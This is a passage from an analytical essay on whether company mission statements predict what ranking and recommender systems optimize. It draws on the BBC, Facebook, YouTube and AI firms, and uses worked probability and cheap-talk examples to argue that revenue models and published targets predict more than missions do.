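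But the BBC had no measure of impartiality or breadth for a model to maximize. Once a recommender was live, staff judged it by click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click. They knew this was crude and were working on better measures. They had also considered measuring whether people came back, much as commercial platforms do.

The mission therefore had more effect on who could block a launch than on what the BBC measured afterwards. Suppose a new algorithm raises clicks by 5 percent but keeps recommending a comedy about lawyers to people reading about a murder trial. A company that decided on clicks alone would ship it, while the BBC's editors could stop it. A reader of the charter might well have predicted the editors' power, but would have been wrong to expect a system that maximized how much people learned.

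Clicks are also a safer proxy at the BBC than on YouTube. The BBC makes or commissions everything it recommends, and editors have already checked it, so even a recommender optimized for clicks would choose among programmes and articles that met the BBC's standards.

At Swedish Radio, another public broadcaster, editors grade news items for importance, for how long they will stay relevant and for how well they meet public service values, and software uses the grades to rank them. This is much closer to ranking by the mission. It is practical partly because a newsroom produces few enough items for people to grade. A language model could grade far more, as researchers have shown by scoring the values expressed in posts on X.

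Neither broadcaster's case isolates the effect of its mission, because both also have unusual funding. Swedish Radio might rank news by importance because of its public service remit, or because it has no advertisers who would prefer a different ranking.

### Facebook's new mission in 2017

A company that changes its mission but keeps its business model is a better test. In June 2017, Facebook replaced its mission of making the world "more open and connected" with one about building community and bringing the world closer together. Seven months later, it announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions".

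Facebook also set a numerical target for its new mission. Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted to help a billion people join what he called meaningful communities, up from about 100 million, and that Facebook had built software to suggest groups to them. Someone who believed the announcement could have predicted that Facebook would recommend more groups, so the mission, or at least its target, was useful for predicting what the software would do.

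The 2018 ranking change is weaker evidence, because Facebook was already moving in that direction before it rewrote its mission. In June 2016, it announced that it would rank posts from friends and family higher, so someone who had read only that announcement could have predicted the direction of the 2018 change. Employees were also worried during 2017 that people were commenting and sharing less. That worry could have led to both the new mission and the new ranking, in which case the mission reflected the company's strategy but didn't cause the ranking change. The mission could still have helped predict the change, but the 2016 announcement was a better predictor.

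Coincidence is also possible. If Facebook made one major ranking change a year on average, at random times, any seven-month period would have a 44 percent chance of including at least one. The match in subject matter makes coincidence less likely than that, but this is only one case.

Facebook later moved the other way under the same mission. In July 2022, Zuckerberg told investors that about 15 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds came from accounts they didn't follow, and that he expected this share to more than double by the end of 2023. Showing people more posts from strangers fits poorly with a mission to build community. The change would have been much easier to predict from the success of TikTok, which mostly shows people videos by strangers, than from Facebook's mission.

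Google's mission stayed the same when YouTube moved from clicks to watch time in 2012, so it gave no warning of that change either.

### How much a common statement can tell a reader

A mission statement is evidence of what a company's systems optimize only if companies with one objective are more likely to publish it than companies with another. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 percent of ranking systems learn from *user-reported value*, meaning what people say in surveys about whether something was worth their time. Suppose also that 95 percent of the companies that build these systems publish a mission about benefiting users, as do 90 percent of the companies that build other ranking systems.

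Out of 1,000 systems, 200 learn from user-reported value, and 190 of those belong to companies with a user-benefit mission. Of the other 800, 720 do. A reader who sees such a mission should therefore put the probability that the system learns from user-reported value at

190 / (190 + 720) = 0.209

or about 21 percent. The mission has raised the estimate by less than one percentage point. Its absence would be more informative, since only 10 of the 90 systems without one learn from user-reported value, or 11 percent, but few companies leave it out.

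Here are the results for other invented statements, again starting from 20 percent.

| Statement | Published by companies whose systems learn from user-reported value | Published by other companies | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission to benefit users | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Mission with unusual wording | 19% | 18% | 21% |
| Mission that says users will judge the result | 30% | 10% | 43% |
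| Survey target with audited results and a penalty for missing it | 10% | 1% | 71% |

The unusual wording is much rarer than the ordinary mission but no more informative, because companies it describes and companies it doesn't are almost equally likely to use it. Rarity makes a statement more informative only when the companies that avoid it are mostly those it doesn't describe. A promise with serious consequences for breaking it can produce that difference, since a company that doesn't expect to keep it has more reason not to make it.

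The 95 and 90 percent figures are close to reality. CECP (2026), a group that promotes corporate purpose, reports that 92 percent of companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies around the world, have a purpose statement. Because these statements are so common, the fact that a company has one is only weak evidence of what its system optimizes, however honest the company is. Even if every company whose system learned from user-reported value had a statement, finding one could raise a 20 percent estimate that a company's system learned this way only to 0.20 divided by 0.92, or about 22 percent.

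### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it does the speaker no harm, whether or not it is true. Dammann and Lawrence argue that the Business Roundtable statement wasn't cheap talk, because a chief executive who signs it and then acts against it risks public embarrassment and a reputation for dishonesty. Executives who don't share its values are more likely to act against them, so they should expect signing to harm them more.

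To see when this works, let b be what a company gains from a statement, L what it loses if people catch it breaking its word, and p the chance that they do. It pays to publish the statement if

b > p × L

Suppose b is 5 and L is 40. A sincere company seldom breaks its word, so it has a 5 percent chance of being caught. Its expected loss is 2, which is less than b, so it publishes. An insincere company has a 50 percent chance of being caught and an expected loss of 20, so it doesn't publish. Readers can then tell which company is sincere by whether it publishes. But if the wording is so vague that hardly anyone could prove a breach, the chances might fall to 1 and 2 percent. The expected losses would be 0.4 and 0.8, so both companies would publish, and readers couldn't tell from the statement which one was sincere.

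TikTok's mission belongs in the second case because nobody could show that TikTok had failed to "bring joy". Amazon takes a somewhat greater risk by calling itself customer-centric, because people can compare an ad in its search results with a better product listed below it.

A company can gain a lot from stating its aims. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Corporate Intent* (2026) describes an experiment in which investors paid a premium for companies whose chief executives said they wanted to protect the environment. The premium was about the same when executives said they also wanted to maximize profits. A company can therefore get most of the benefit of stating a noble aim without giving up profit maximization, as long as it doesn't say which comes first.

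Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023), in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under the Bus*, found that Twitter's leaders negotiated the company's 2022 sale to Elon Musk for the benefit of shareholders and themselves, and disregarded both employees and the mission the company had promoted for years. Bebchuk and colleagues consider this consistent with the view that mission statements are "mostly for show". But the sale was an extreme case, because a lot of money was at stake and the directors had strong legal reasons to focus on the price. The same leaders might have taken the mission more seriously in decisions with less money at stake, such as how much a reply should count when ranking posts.

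### Other reasons for the weak link

Executives can also sincerely believe in a vague mission and still choose an objective that nobody could have predicted from it, because the mission is compatible with so many objectives. This fits Bartkus and Glassman's finding that mentions of specific issues in mission statements tracked companies' conduct better than mentions of broad stakeholder groups did. Vagueness also makes sincerity hard to judge from outside, because a sincere company can end up with the same feed as an insincere one.

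The BBC's experience suggests that measurement is part of the problem even when an organization's aims are sincere. The BBC had a legal duty, editors with real power and no domestic advertisers, but it still judged live recommenders by clicks because clicks were what it could measure. A public broadcaster also has to show that people use what they pay for, so it was under some pressure to raise engagement. But the BBC lets its editors hold back a recommender, so insincerity is a poor explanation for its reliance on clicks.

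In most of these cases, the revenue model predicts what the system optimizes better than the mission does. The companies behind Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT have very different missions, but each has tried to get people to come back, and each offers a free service that now carries ads. Amazon earns money when people buy things or click on ads, and the disputes about its search results concern those two sources of income.

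Revenue models are also limited predictors. Nobody could have inferred from them that the BBC would count clicks, that Instagram would aim for sessions instead of minutes, or that X would give a copied link four times the weight of a reply. They are most useful for guessing a company metric and much less useful for guessing weights. They also do not always explain when a metric changes, since YouTube depended on advertising both when it ranked by clicks and when it switched to watch time.

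Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic can now test whether mission or revenue model is the better predictor, because their missions are similar but only OpenAI sells ads. If the revenue model matters more, OpenAI should put increasing effort into shopping questions and other conversations that advertisers will pay for, and Anthropic should not. Return visits would be a poor measure because OpenAI tracked them before it had ads, and subscription businesses need them too.

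### Charters, benefit corporations and published targets

A legal duty can make an organization's mission harder to abandon, and so more credible, without making it more specific. The BBC's charter is the strongest example here, because a regulator can hold the BBC to it. The charter gave editors a reason to insist on checking recommenders, but it didn't specify a quantity for the recommenders to maximize.

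Public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, are a weaker form. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people it affects. This protects directors who give up some profit for the mission, a choice that is harder to justify under ordinary Delaware law. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so a user who thinks ChatGPT is too flattering can't. Directors also have wide discretion, and a stated benefit as broad as "the long-term benefit of humanity" could justify almost any choice of training reward.

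French law can make a company's mission easier to check. Since 2019, a company in France has been able to become a *société à mission* by writing social or environmental objectives into its articles of association. A committee follows its progress, an independent body checks whether it is meeting the objectives, and a company that fails can lose the right to use the label. Whether these checks would reveal what a ranking system optimizes depends on the objectives the company writes. "Promote healthy conversation" would be nearly as hard to check as an ordinary mission statement.

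Rajgopal, whose study found no improvement among the Business Roundtable signatories, doubts the value of promises that nobody can enforce. "[T]hen why bother with it?" he asked in an interview with Columbia Business School. He thinks customers are the best remaining check. But they can only punish a broken promise they know about, and few people can tell what a feed maximizes by using it.

A published target would be more useful than a mission statement, because it gives outsiders a number to ask about. Zuckerberg's goal of a billion people in meaningful communities predicted more about Facebook's software than the mission he announced with it. But a target is also a proxy, and software can raise the number of people in groups by recommending groups that are bad for them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that an internal Facebook study from 2016 had attributed 64 percent of extremist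 group joins to the company's recommendation tools.

A better target for a feed might be that, by a fixed date, 70 percent of a random sample of users will tell an outside survey firm that their time on it was well spent. A company could still game the wording of the question or improve the results by driving away unhappy users, but it would be much harder to publish that target while ignoring what users think.
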